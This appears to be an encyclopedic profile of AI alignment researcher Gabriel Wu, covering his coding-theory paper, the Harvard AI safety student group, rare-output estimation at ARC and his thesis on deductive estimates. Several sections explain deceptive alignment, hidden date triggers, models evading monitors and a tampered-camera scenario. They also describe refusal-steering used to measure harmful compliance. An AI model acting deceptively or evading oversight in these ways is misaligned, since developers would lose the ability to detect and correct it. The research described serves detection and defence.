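# Gabriel Wu: career and published work, from Harvard to the Alignment Research Center and OpenAI

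## Harvard: studies, first papers and the AI safety student group

Gabriel Wu is an AI alignment researcher at OpenAI. He studied mathematics and computer science at Harvard as a member of the class of 2025, and directed a student group there that works on the risks of advanced AI. His first paper, on error-correcting codes, came out in 2023. In 2024 he published a survey of Harvard students about generative AI. That year he also published a paper on estimating the probability of rare model outputs, as a visiting researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley, California. His undergraduate thesis of March 2025 is about understanding neural networks by deduction. At OpenAI he has worked on training models to confess misbehaviour.

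Most of this work concerns language models, the neural networks inside chatbots. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Token i, with logit z_i, then gets the probability exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j, where T is a setting called the temperature. If there were only three possible tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At temperature 0.5 the first would rise to about 87 per cent, and at temperature 0 the model always outputs the token with the highest logit. The model adds the chosen token to the text and runs again.

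Developers first train such a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers. A person, a second model or an automatic check, such as running code to see whether it works, gives each answer a numerical score called the reward. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want, and nobody writes aims into the model by hand.

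That gap is one source of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, including when the systems become more capable than people. *Our Mission*, a statement by the AI Safety Student Team, the Harvard group that Wu directed, describes one feared outcome, in which an AI acquires goals in training that conflict with human values and turns against people to pursue them. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model behaves well in training only because it recognises training, and pursues other goals after deployment. Rewarding good behaviour would not correct such a model, since it already behaves well whenever it detects training. Ordinary testing could miss the problem for the same reason.

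### Studies and a paper on codes

Sources differ on Wu's degrees. In March 2025, Wu was a candidate for a joint Bachelor of Arts in Computer Science and Mathematics, according to the title page of Wu's thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*. Wu's profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a master's in computer science. Harvard's repository lists the work as a bachelor's thesis in a record of May 2025, which is consistent with both accounts. Wu may have planned a joint degree and finished with two separate ones, but neither the thesis nor the profile confirms this.

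Sitan Chen advised the thesis. The second reader was Madhu Sudan, a theoretical computer scientist who had taught Wu throughout his four years at Harvard and co-wrote Wu's first paper. That paper, *Testing Tensor Products of Algebraic Codes* (Garg, Sudan and Wu, 2024), studies a question in the theory of error-correcting codes and is unrelated to AI. Wu dates the work to 2023 in a list of publications, and it appeared in 2025 at RANDOM, a conference on randomness in computation.

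An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some symbols have changed. A message of k symbols becomes a codeword of n symbols, and the code's distance is the smallest number of positions in which two codewords differ. In the Reed–Solomon code, the standard example, the k symbols are the coefficients of a polynomial of degree below k, and the codeword lists the polynomial's values at n points. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than k − 1 points, so any two codewords differ in at least n − k + 1 places.

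A local test of a code checks whether a long string is a codeword, or close to one, by reading only a small part of it. Computer scientists use such tests to build proofs that a verifier can check by reading a few symbols, and related ideas appear in recent codes for quantum computers. Tensor product codes, whose codewords are n-by-n grids of symbols with every row in one code and every column in another, have a natural local test. The test picks a row or column at random and measures how far it is from the relevant code, which requires reading n of the grid's n² symbols.

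The difficulty is that all the rows might be nearly right, and all the columns nearly right, with no valid grid anywhere near. A tensor product is robustly testable if this cannot happen. In symbols, there must be a constant ρ above zero such that every grid F satisfies

ρ · δ(F, valid grids) ≤ ½ [δ(F, grids with valid rows) + δ(F, grids with valid columns)],

where δ is the share of symbols that one would have to change to get from F to the nearest grid of that kind. Ben-Sasson and Sudan, in *Robust Locally Testable Codes and Products of Codes* (2006), raised the question whether every code with a large enough distance has this property. Paul Valiant found codes that do not, and the search moved to particular families.

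Garg and colleagues prove robustness for algebraic geometry codes, which generalise Reed–Solomon codes. They assume a sequence of codes C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, all of length n, where C(ℓ) has dimension (message length) at least ℓ − g and distance at least n − ℓ. They also assume that multiplying a codeword of C(ℓ) by a codeword of C(m), position by position, gives a codeword of C(ℓ + m), just as multiplying two polynomials adds their degrees. The genus g limits how far the codes fall short of the best possible trade-off between message length and distance. They prove that the tensor product of two such codes is robustly testable whenever ℓ exceeds both g and a fixed constant, and n is greater than a constant times (ℓ + g)². The proof uses 15 for both constants and ρ = 1/200.

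The proof starts from two repaired copies of the grid. R replaces each row of the original with the nearest codeword, and C does the same for each column. The copies disagree in places. Within a small subgrid, counting dimensions shows that some nonzero grid E, valid for slightly larger codes, equals zero at every disagreement. On that subgrid, E times R therefore equals E times C, and by the multiplication rule this product is valid for still larger codes. Distinct codewords differ in many places, so the equality must also hold on nearly the whole grid. The last step is to find a patch where E is never zero. R and C must coincide there, and the patch extends to a single valid grid close to both.

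The result falls between two earlier ones for Reed–Solomon codes. Arora and Safra needed codewords whose length grew with the cube of the dimension, while Polishchuk and Spielman needed only linear growth. The new proof avoids the facts special to polynomials, such as unique factorisation, that the linear proof relies on, but it needs long codewords as a result. With genus 1 and ℓ = 20, the theorem requires more than 6,615 symbols to carry a message of about 20. It also applies only when the genus is below roughly the square root of the length, which the three authors acknowledge limits its use. Within that limit, they believe their codes are the first explicit family since Reed–Solomon to be robustly testable without relying on checks that each involve only a bounded number of symbols.

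### The AI safety student group

At about the time of this paper, Wu still expected an academic career. Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024), a profile of the student and chess player Naomi Bashkansky, recounts a 2023 conversation between the two. Wu admitted that it was hard to leave the path towards academia. Bashkansky answered that the few people who can influence how AI develops have a duty to do so, even if academia would be more comfortable. By March 2024, Wu was planning a career in AI safety and directing the student group they both belonged to.

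Alexander Davies had founded that group in spring 2022, as the Harvard AI Safety Team, after starting machine learning research and encountering the argument that increasingly powerful systems might endanger humanity. At first, about 15 students from Harvard and MIT read alignment papers together once a week. The group grew that autumn, as the organisers describe in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, a late 2022 post that also covers a sister group at MIT. More than 230 people applied to an introductory fellowship, about 130 enrolled in 13 weekly reading groups, and about 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote the post. Participants read during the two-hour meetings because the organisers had found that this improved comprehension and discussion. The Harvard and MIT groups also opened an office at Harvard, held two retreats and paired 20 students with research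 mentors. The organisers thought they had spent too much effort on beginners and too little on members ready for advanced work.

In March 2023 the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, reported that the AI safety group had 35 members from Harvard and MIT, and roughly 50 more students in its fellowship. Davies was still director, with Max Nadeau as deputy, and Wu was not yet in charge of any of the group's work. Members' research included ways to detect anomalous behaviour by AI systems and a project to find which components inside a model produce a given behaviour.

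The group's name changed between March and October 2023. That October, Kim and Martinez (2023) reported in *AI Model Based on Harvard President Gay Allegedly Included Instructions Invoking Racist Stereotypes* that the group had complained about another student club's chatbot. A correction to the article gave the group's name as the AI Safety Student Team and added that Harvard did not recognise it as a student organisation. The lack of recognition may be partly why "Harvard" was dropped from the front of the name, though the article does not explain the change. By October 2023, Nikola Jurković was deputy director.

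Wu's term as director has no published start or end date. Harvard Magazine described him as director in March 2024. The AI Safety Student Team still described him as director that autumn, with Jurković as deputy, in its post *AISST's 2024 Summer in Research* (2024). He therefore led the group for at least part of two academic years.

It is hard to establish what changed in that time. Harvard Magazine reported that the group had about 60 undergraduate and graduate students, that a philanthropic donor paid for its office and operations, and that its leaders still hoped for official recognition. The Crimson had reported 35 members a year earlier, but the two figures may not be comparable, because the Crimson counted fellowship participants separately and the magazine may not have. The group's activities were much the same as before. Bashkansky, as director of technical programmes, helped to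 run the semester-long introductory reading group and led weekend machine learning sessions for members with less technical background. The AI Safety Student Team's website lists reading topics that include the inner workings of neural networks, learning from human feedback and tests for dangerous capabilities, as well as a separate course on AI policy. Wu justified the group to the magazine by saying that no Harvard class treated the subject in the way its members thought about it.

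In an autumn 2024 post, the group reported more than 24 papers and policy works by members since June of that year. This is weak evidence about Wu's leadership, because the members include doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and AI company employees, many of whom did the work elsewhere, and three of the papers are about medical imaging. But it does show that undergraduates in the group had experienced researchers around them. In the thesis, Wu thanks the group for its community.

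### The Harvard survey of 2024

That count includes the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, which Wu and Jurković, the director and deputy, wrote with Shikoh Hirabayashi and Rishab Jain. They released it on June 2, 2024. It is based on answers from 326 undergraduates, and Wu describes it as the first Harvard survey of student perspectives on AI.

Almost 90 per cent of the students surveyed used generative AI, and roughly a quarter of these users had begun to substitute it for office hours and required reading. Half of the students worried that AI would harm their job prospects, and more than half wanted Harvard to offer more classes on its future impact, which fits Wu's complaint to Harvard Magazine a few months earlier. According to the AI Safety Student Team's summary, 40 per cent agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and a similar share expected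 AI systems to surpass humans in almost all regards within 30 years.

These percentages are only a rough estimate for Harvard students as a whole. Even a random sample of 326 would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, and students interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. Such a bias would matter more for the 40 per cent figure on extinction, a question close to the purpose of the group that two of the authors led, than for the finding on AI use, where the majority is very large.

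The survey is best read as a record of how things stood by early June 2024. Similar surveys followed elsewhere. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) draws on a survey conducted from December 2024 to February 2025 at Middlebury College, a liberal arts college in Vermont. The researchers emailed every student and sent two reminders. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025), gathered more than 1,000 responses in November 2025, 659 of them from undergraduates, and compared the undergraduates' fields of study with enrolment figures to check for bias.

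## 2024: estimating rare model outputs at the Alignment Research Center

Wu's other 2024 paper came out of his visit to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation that Paul Christiano founded to study alignment, mainly through theory. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, which Wu wrote with Jacob Hilton of ARC, compares ways to estimate how often a model produces an output too rare to turn up in ordinary testing. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, made it a spotlight paper in 2025. ARC called it the organisation's first empirical paper in a post about the work, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*.

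ARC has not published the dates of Wu's visit. Christiano contributed to the project before leaving ARC in April 2024, so it had begun by then, around the time Wu was directing the student group at Harvard. Hilton (2025) said in an October talk, *Low probability estimation*, that the experiments took place in 2024, while Wu was visiting ARC. Wu is the paper's first author, and the acknowledgements credit Christiano with a significant role in advising the project and David Matolcsi and George Robinson with theoretical contributions.

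### Why sampling fails

Low probability estimation starts from a model M, a distribution D over its inputs, and some yes-or-no property of its output. The task is to estimate how often an input drawn from D leads to an output with that property, when this happens too seldom to appear in a random sample. Wu and Hilton studied a very simple version. Their models run at temperature 0, so each input x leads to exactly one next token, M(x). For a chosen target token t, the quantity to estimate is

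Pr[M(x) = t], where x is drawn from D.

The obvious way to estimate an event's probability is to run the model on randomly drawn inputs and count how often the event occurs. Wu and Hilton gave each method about 65,536 (2^16) model calls. With that many calls, the count for an event of probability 10^-7 is zero more than 99% of the time. It would almost certainly also be zero at 10^-10 or 10^-20, so a count of zero does not distinguish between these probabilities.

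Such small probabilities can still matter because a system may process far more inputs after release than it did in training, and some failures might be unacceptable even once. The inputs can also change, for example when an attacker chooses them, so a failure that was very rare in training may become common. Deceptive alignment is an extreme case of this. To test for it, Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the chance of a catastrophic output on inputs drawn from a distribution broad enough to give every possible real-world input at least a tiny probability.

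### Importance sampling

Two of the paper's four methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a new distribution q in which the event is common. They correct for the change by weighting each input that produces the event by p(x)/q(x), its original probability divided by its new one.

Suppose an event occurs only if one particular token, out of 1,000 equally likely ones, appears in both of two positions, so its probability is 10^-6. If q picks that token half the time in each position, about a quarter of draws produce the event. Each of those draws has weight 10^-6 ÷ ¼ = 4 × 10^-6, and the rest count as zero, so the weights average to about 10^-6, the correct probability. A few dozen draws are enough for a good estimate.

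This method can underestimate the probability of an event that can happen in more than one way. If a second pair of tokens also triggered the event, the true probability would be 2 × 10^-6. But this q would produce the second pair only about once in four million draws, so a run of 65,536 draws would nearly always miss it and give half the true value. A good q has to make the event common while covering the different ways it can happen.

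Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) builds q one position at a time. It runs a batch of 256 inputs and computes the gradient of the target's logit, which approximates how much that logit would change if a different token stood in a given position. The averages give a score s_i(x_i) for every token x_i at every position i. The new distribution for that position is

q_i(x_i) ∝ p_i(x_i) · exp(s_i(x_i)/T),

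where p_i is the original distribution and T controls how strongly the scores count. The next batch comes from this new distribution and refines the scores. After 256 rounds, ITGIS averages the weighted hits from all the batches.

Because ITGIS treats every position separately, it cannot single out inputs whose last two tokens are identical, even if the target's logit is high only for those. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores whole inputs instead:

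q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T),

where M_t(x) is the target's logit on input x. Drawing from this distribution directly would require a score for every possible input, so MHIS takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step it picks a position and uses the gradient to propose a replacement token. It then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit each input, in the long run, as often as q prescribes. MHIS runs 32 walks in parallel, discards the first 1,024 steps of each, and uses the next 2,048 for its estimate. Wu and Hilton adapted the way it proposes tokens from an algorithm for finding prompts that get past a model's safety training.

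### Activation extrapolation

Importance sampling gives a positive estimate only if it finds an input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton's other two methods, which use activation extrapolation, can give one without finding such an input. They fit a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and estimate the rare event's probability from the distribution's tail.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the model's last internal layer, a vector of 512 numbers from which a linear calculation produces all the logits. It records this vector for *n* = 65,536 ordinary inputs and rescales the results so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then looks for the shortest vector in the rescaled space that would make the model output the target, and splits each recorded vector into a part *a* along that direction and a remainder *b*. Combining every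 *a* with every *b* gives *n*², or about 4.3 billion, synthetic vectors, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target. For any given *b*, the values of *a* that would produce the target form a single interval, so a computer can sort the *a*'s and count the matches without checking every pair.

Mixing parts from different inputs relies on the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until someone points out a specific relation between them. The rescaling makes a and b uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other in other ways, which would bias the estimate.

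QLD's advantage over ordinary sampling also depends on how evenly the two parts influence the event. Wu and Hilton calculate this for a simple case in which a and b are single, normally distributed numbers. If the event depends on a alone, QLD needs about 1/p samples for an event of probability p, the same as ordinary sampling. If it depends equally on a and b, QLD needs only about 1/√p. For p = 10^-8, that is 10,000 samples instead of 100 million. If b counts twice as much as a, QLD needs about 28,000.

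Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), the simplest of the four methods, measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest one. It treats this shortfall as normally distributed and calculates the probability that it reaches zero. If the average shortfall were five standard deviations, the probability would be about 3 × 10^-7. In practice, Wu and Hilton used a slightly different formula with fitted constants. According to Hilton, QLD grew out of an attempt to model the logits as normally distributed. The tails did not fit, but the idea of splitting the vectors in two turned out to be useful.

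### The experiment and its results

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on three small transformers (the standard type of network for language models), with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, each drawing its tokens independently. One produces strings of hexadecimal digits, and others produce random English words, Spanish words or fragments of Python code. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. They chose 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. With hexadecimal strings, only 159 tokens fell in this range for the two-layer model and 135 for the four-layer model, so they used them all. They developed the methods on four distributions and kept the other four for a final test, which gave similar results.

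They scored the estimates by the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it equals

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, about 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, and about 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. An estimate of zero would make the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first transformed each estimate x to ax^c + b, fitting the constants to the true probabilities of the other tokens.

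The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions; lower is better. The constant is the best single guess for all tokens, and ordinary sampling can do only about as well at these probabilities.

| Model | Constant | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

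Both importance sampling methods beat QLD at every size, and GLD is barely better than a constant guess. ITGIS is best on the one-layer model, but it gets worse as the models grow, and MHIS overtakes it. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS ignores. The gap is widest on a distribution of prompts that follow a pattern ("A for American R for Return" and so on), where MHIS has a loss of 0.55 on the four-layer model and ITGIS has a loss of 2.30. ITGIS does better on some other distributions. On Spanish words, for example, it beats MHIS at all three sizes.

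QLD comes first in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution: Spanish words on the one-layer model. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved but then levelled off, still behind importance sampling. They attribute this shortfall to the independence assumption, because an uneven split between a and b should matter less as samples accumulate.

The ranking depends on the scoring, however. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the fitted curve uses true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application. They repeated the test on the same benchmark with a loss that needs no curve because it stays finite when an estimate is zero. Without the curve, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate. They also introduced GA-AMLS, a method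 that searches the space of internal values in stages. Each stage keeps the vectors that come closest to producing the target, varies them, and raises the threshold for the next stage. Eight stages that each keep a tenth of the vectors would give an estimated probability of 10^-8.

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, GA-AMLS beat all the older methods on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD did better than GA-AMLS because its errors tended to be overestimates. The second comparison may be more relevant to safety checks, where missing a danger is usually worse than a false alarm. The probabilities used as ground truth are imprecise at the bottom of the range, since an event of probability 10^-9 occurs only about four times in 2^32 samples.

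### The case for the losing method

Despite their results, Wu and Hilton remained more interested in activation extrapolation. One reason is that the probability of a rare event can be easy to estimate even when inputs that cause it are practically impossible to find. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits, designed so that finding an input that gives a chosen result is infeasible. Importance sampling would find no such input and estimate the probability as zero. Treating the bits as independent coin flips immediately gives an estimate of 2^-256.

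In an example closer to the worry about AI, Hilton described a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032, then does something completely different. Testers could try to trigger the change with fake newspaper articles, but a capable model might detect inconsistencies. In the example, three neurons each check one detail, and the model misbehaves only if all three fire. If each fires on one input in 1,000, the presumption of independence gives a 10^-9 probability of misbehavior, even if nobody can write an article that passes all three checks. Developers could then train the model to lower that probability.

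This kind of training is the other reason for their interest. Lowering an importance sampling estimate means finding inputs that cause the failure and training the model on them, which is essentially adversarial training, an established technique. Protection against one way of searching for failures often carries over poorly to another. QLD does not correspond to any search for bad inputs, so lowering its estimate would be a new way to make failures rarer. Latent adversarial training is an existing alternative that looks for harmful changes to a model's internal values instead of its inputs.

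These arguments support a kind of method that does not yet exist more than they support QLD. QLD uses only the last layer, and Hilton said that the methods ARC hopes for would make much more use of the earlier layers. The paper does not test QLD on a hidden trigger or use it to train a model. The comparison with ITGIS and MHIS may also make QLD look better than it should, since ARC noted that more advanced sampling methods might have beaten those two. ARC said the team had not tried them because it cared more about activation extrapolation. Someone also still has to choose the input distribution. When a listener asked Hilton why a probability under one distribution should be informative about a different one, he replied that adversarial training has the same problem, and conceded that this might not be a very good answer.

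### From single tokens to whole answers

Wu and Hilton name two main limits of their experiments. The inputs consist of independent tokens, unlike real text, and the outputs studied are single tokens. A single unwanted token is not a realistic danger because a simple filter could block it. The two researchers worry about behaviour that would involve long outputs or actions in the outside world. Later researchers have made the most progress on output length.

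In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues used a small test set to forecast the worst risk across a large set of prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that sampling took too much computation, so Jones and colleagues measured each test prompt's risk by the probability of one fixed harmful answer. Angell and colleagues instead estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They put 313 harmful requests to five chat models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it always chose the highest-scoring token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent when it answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1.

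To measure such probabilities with fewer samples, they shifted the model's internal values in a direction that makes refusals less likely, sampled from this altered model, and reweighted the answers. This matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 are enough for a probability of around 10^-4. They also found that an innocent rewording of a request can change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor predictor of what happens after release.

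In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used random walks to study 100-token continuations by a small model trained on children's stories. At each step, their method cuts the text at some point and lets the model write a new ending. They could measure how often the model writes very hard-to-read text, even at frequencies orders of magnitude too low to estimate by direct sampling. But in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tried this approach on events with known probabilities below about 10^-5, and it produced no examples of them.

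Yang and colleagues trained a copy of the model to make the rare event more common, while keeping the copy close enough to the original for the importance weights to stay stable. Training required no examples of the event, only a smoother measure of how close the model was to producing it. They tested more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10^-9, on models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events with probabilities between 10^-7 and 10^-9, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the compute used for training. The estimates are still rough. With 128 samples each on the smaller model, 95 per cent of estimates for events below 10^-7 fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average.

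A 2026 post by Pernice and Aranguri also uses extrapolation, but in a different form. They blend the logits of a chat model with those of a version that no longer refuses harmful requests, measure how often the blend complies at mixtures where compliance is common, and extend the trend to the original model. Their method identified which prompts the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts as well as direct sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer samples. It also beat importance sampling, though the importance sampling they tested drew straight from the altered model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use. The method assumes that the logarithm of the compliance rate follows a straight line, which held in their tests but may not hold elsewhere.

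All four of these methods keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's own random choices lead to a rare answer. Wu and Hilton instead estimated how often a random input causes a rare output in a model that makes no random choices. A hidden trigger falls under Wu and Hilton's problem, because sampling more answers to prompts without the trigger may never reveal it. Progress on that problem has been slower, and Parulekar and Liu's experiments still use independent tokens and single-token outputs.

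ARC itself returned to simpler networks. In the 2025 talk, Hilton described its guiding conjecture, the matching sampling principle, which holds that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, some calculation based on the network's structure should estimate it at least as well, although someone may first have to point out the relevant structure. ARC's paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for this in multilayer perceptrons (a basic type of neural network) with random weights. The paper's first author is Wilson Wu, not Gabriel Wu.

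Their method starts from a normal distribution of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the approximate averages and correlations of the network's internal values, along with finer details of their distribution. It does this without running any inputs through the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its squared error was in some cases less than a hundredth of sampling's for the same amount of computation, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. Hilton says trained networks are much harder because they contain a lot of structure that such a calculation would have to find and use.

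## 2025: a thesis on understanding neural networks by deduction

Gabriel Wu had argued for such calculations more than a year earlier, in his undergraduate thesis of March 2025, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*. He did most of the work at ARC. The thesis reprints the rare-outputs experiments, but much of it is new. In the first half, Wu discusses what it would mean to explain a network's behaviour from its structure. He calls this half philosophy because the ideas have no formal framework yet. In the last chapter, he tests a method of this kind on very small networks.

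### Induction and deduction

An inductive estimate generalises from cases. Running a network on 1,000 random inputs to estimate its average error is inductive, and so is believing Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) because computers have confirmed it up to 4 × 10^18. A deductive estimate works from the definition of what is being estimated, as a proof does, but may include steps that are only plausible.

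One of Wu's examples is the number of valid Sudoku grids, in which every row, column and 3-by-3 subgrid contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. There are 9^81 ways to write digits in the 81 cells, and nine random digits are all different with probability 9!/9^9, or about 0.0009. Treating the 27 constraints as independent gives

9^81 × (9!/9^9)^27 ≈ 3 × 10^-5 grids,

which is absurd, since Sudoku grids exist. A better estimate starts from the (9!)^9 grids whose subgrids are all valid. In such a grid, each row or column is valid with probability 9!/504³, or about 0.0028, and treating these 18 constraints as independent gives about 15,000 grids. The true number is about 7 × 10^21.

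The second estimate doesn't account for how rows constrain one another. Three subgrids side by side contain each digit three times, so if two of the rows crossing them are valid, the third must be too. Counting each band of three rows and each band of three columns exactly, while still treating rows and columns as independent of each other, gives an estimate of about 6.7 × 10^21, which is almost exactly right.

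A deductive estimate thus improves when someone points out a relation, but hardly improves with more data alone. Suppose a circuit takes 20 bits and outputs 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling suggests that it nearly always outputs 1. A purely deductive estimator would count those 100 outputs, treat the other 1,048,476 as coin flips, and estimate the average at about 0.50005. Wu grants that inductive arguments are often more convincing. The deductive answer becomes attractive when there is reason to doubt that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones.

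In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of ARC proposed a universal estimator of this kind, written G(X | π). It would take any precisely defined quantity X and a set of arguments π about it, and return a best guess. G would resemble a program that checks proofs, except that someone who picked arguments selectively might lead it to almost any wrong answer, while a sound proof checker never accepts a false theorem. Nobody has built G or settled exactly which properties it should have, and Wu treats it as an aspiration.

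### Covariance propagation

For neural networks, Wu defines a narrower class of methods called deduction-projection estimators (DPEs), which alternate exact steps with simplifications. A DPE starts from a known distribution of inputs and calculates how a layer of the network transforms it. The result is usually too complicated to carry forward, so the DPE replaces it with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, then moves on to the next layer. Without the simplifications, the final answer would be exact.

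In covariance propagation, the simpler family is the normal distributions, and the closest one is the one with the same means and covariances. A network's linear steps are easy to follow. Multiplying by a weight matrix A and adding a vector b turns a mean µ into Aµ + b and a covariance matrix Σ into AΣAᵀ. Between the linear steps comes an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If a value is normal with mean µ and standard deviation σ, its mean after ReLU is

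µΦ(µ/σ) + σφ(µ/σ),

where φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. The covariance of two values after ReLU has no such simple formula. It requires numerical integration, which Wu accepts because a problem with only two dimensions is small enough to explore thoroughly.

For example, a network with a standard normal input x might compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals the absolute value of x. Both x and −x are normal, so the calculation gives the exact mean of the sum, 0.798, and its exact variance, 0.363. The sum is never negative, but the normal distribution with that mean and variance puts about 9 per cent of its probability below zero. If the network then applies another ReLU, the formula gives a mean of 0.824, while the true mean stays at 0.798 because there were no negative values to remove. Such errors get worse as the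 network's internal values move further from a normal distribution.

Covariance propagation does well in cases where sampling is impractical. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x − 10) gives a nonzero output for about one in 10^23 inputs. No feasible amount of sampling would distinguish it from a network that always outputs zero, but covariance propagation does so immediately.

### Why tests of behaviour may not be enough

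Wu wants these estimates for AI alignment, and he describes several ways training could give a model goals that its developers did not intend. Training might reward the wrong thing, as when a chatbot trained to win approval learns to agree with users' mistakes, or it might reward the right thing on too narrow a range of inputs, so that some other goal fits the training data equally well. He worries most about deceptive alignment, because a sufficiently perceptive and patient deceptive model could pass every test of its behaviour before release.

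Testers can give a model fake opportunities to misbehave, but training it on the ones it takes may only teach it to recognise fakes. Other AI systems can monitor it, but a sufficiently capable model might evade any monitoring that people design. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network's internal parts do, does not rely on behaviour. But it usually requires people to understand what they find, and Wu worries that future systems may reason with concepts that people do not have. A deductive estimate also uses the network's internals, but an algorithm would do the reasoning, so people would not need to understand the explanation, which could be as large and unreadable as the network itself.

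He thought the problem was urgent. He wrote that if the trend of early 2025 continued, in under five years AI agents would be able to do most software tasks that take people days or weeks.

The argument is a good reason to want deductive estimates of large models, but it does not show that anyone can make them. To study the core problem, Wu also assumes some things that would be hard to obtain, including a program that reliably recognises catastrophic actions and a formal definition of the inputs a model might receive.

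### The diamond and the camera

Deductive estimates might also reveal when a model gets a good result for a bad reason, a task known as mechanistic anomaly detection. Wu explains it with an example from a 2021 ARC report, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Given a threat x, the system proposes actions M(x), such as opening a trapdoor under a robber. Another model, P, predicts the picture a camera in the vault would take at the end of the day, and a third, R, outputs 1 if the picture shows a diamond. Training rewards the system when R outputs 1, and on the training threats this happens because the diamond is still there.

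A later robbery is too complicated for people to follow. The system proposes actions that nobody understands, and R again outputs 1. The actions may protect the diamond, or they may put a cardboard picture of it in front of the camera while the robbers leave with the real one.

With a universal estimator, one could search for an argument π that explains the good results in training,

G(average of R(P(x, M(x))) | π) ≈ 1,

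and check whether the same π also leads G to expect a 1 for the new threat. If π covers trapdoors and locks but has nothing about cardboard pictures, G would have no reason to expect a diamond on camera, and the operators would reject the plan.

They would also reject many good plans, because an honest security measure that never came up in training would fall outside π too. Wu concedes that there could be far too many of these false alarms. He tentatively proposes installing more cameras and rejecting a plan only if some π that explains the training results leads G to predict that the cameras will disagree. He hopes that an incomplete account of tampering would lead G to predict such a conflict, whereas honest measures would leave the cameras alone. The scheme also needs P to be trustworthy, although P must be about as capable as the system it checks.

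Progress on this idea has been slow. According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account of the agenda, nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it has mostly been set aside for now.

### Whether explanations exist

All these uses require short explanations of what networks do, and mathematics does not guarantee that they exist in general. Some true statements have no proof, and others have only very long ones. Wu relies instead on the No-Coincidence Principle, an informal idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. The reason may be a heuristic argument rather than a proof.

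For example, as one counts up through the primes, those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 nearly always outnumber those that leave remainder 1. This would rarely happen if the two remainders were equally likely, and mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for it. The first 100,000 digits of π contain more odd digits than even ones, but that had about a 50% chance of happening and needs no explanation. A trained network that does far better than random networks of its size is more like the primes, because its performance would be unlikely by chance and so needs an explanation.

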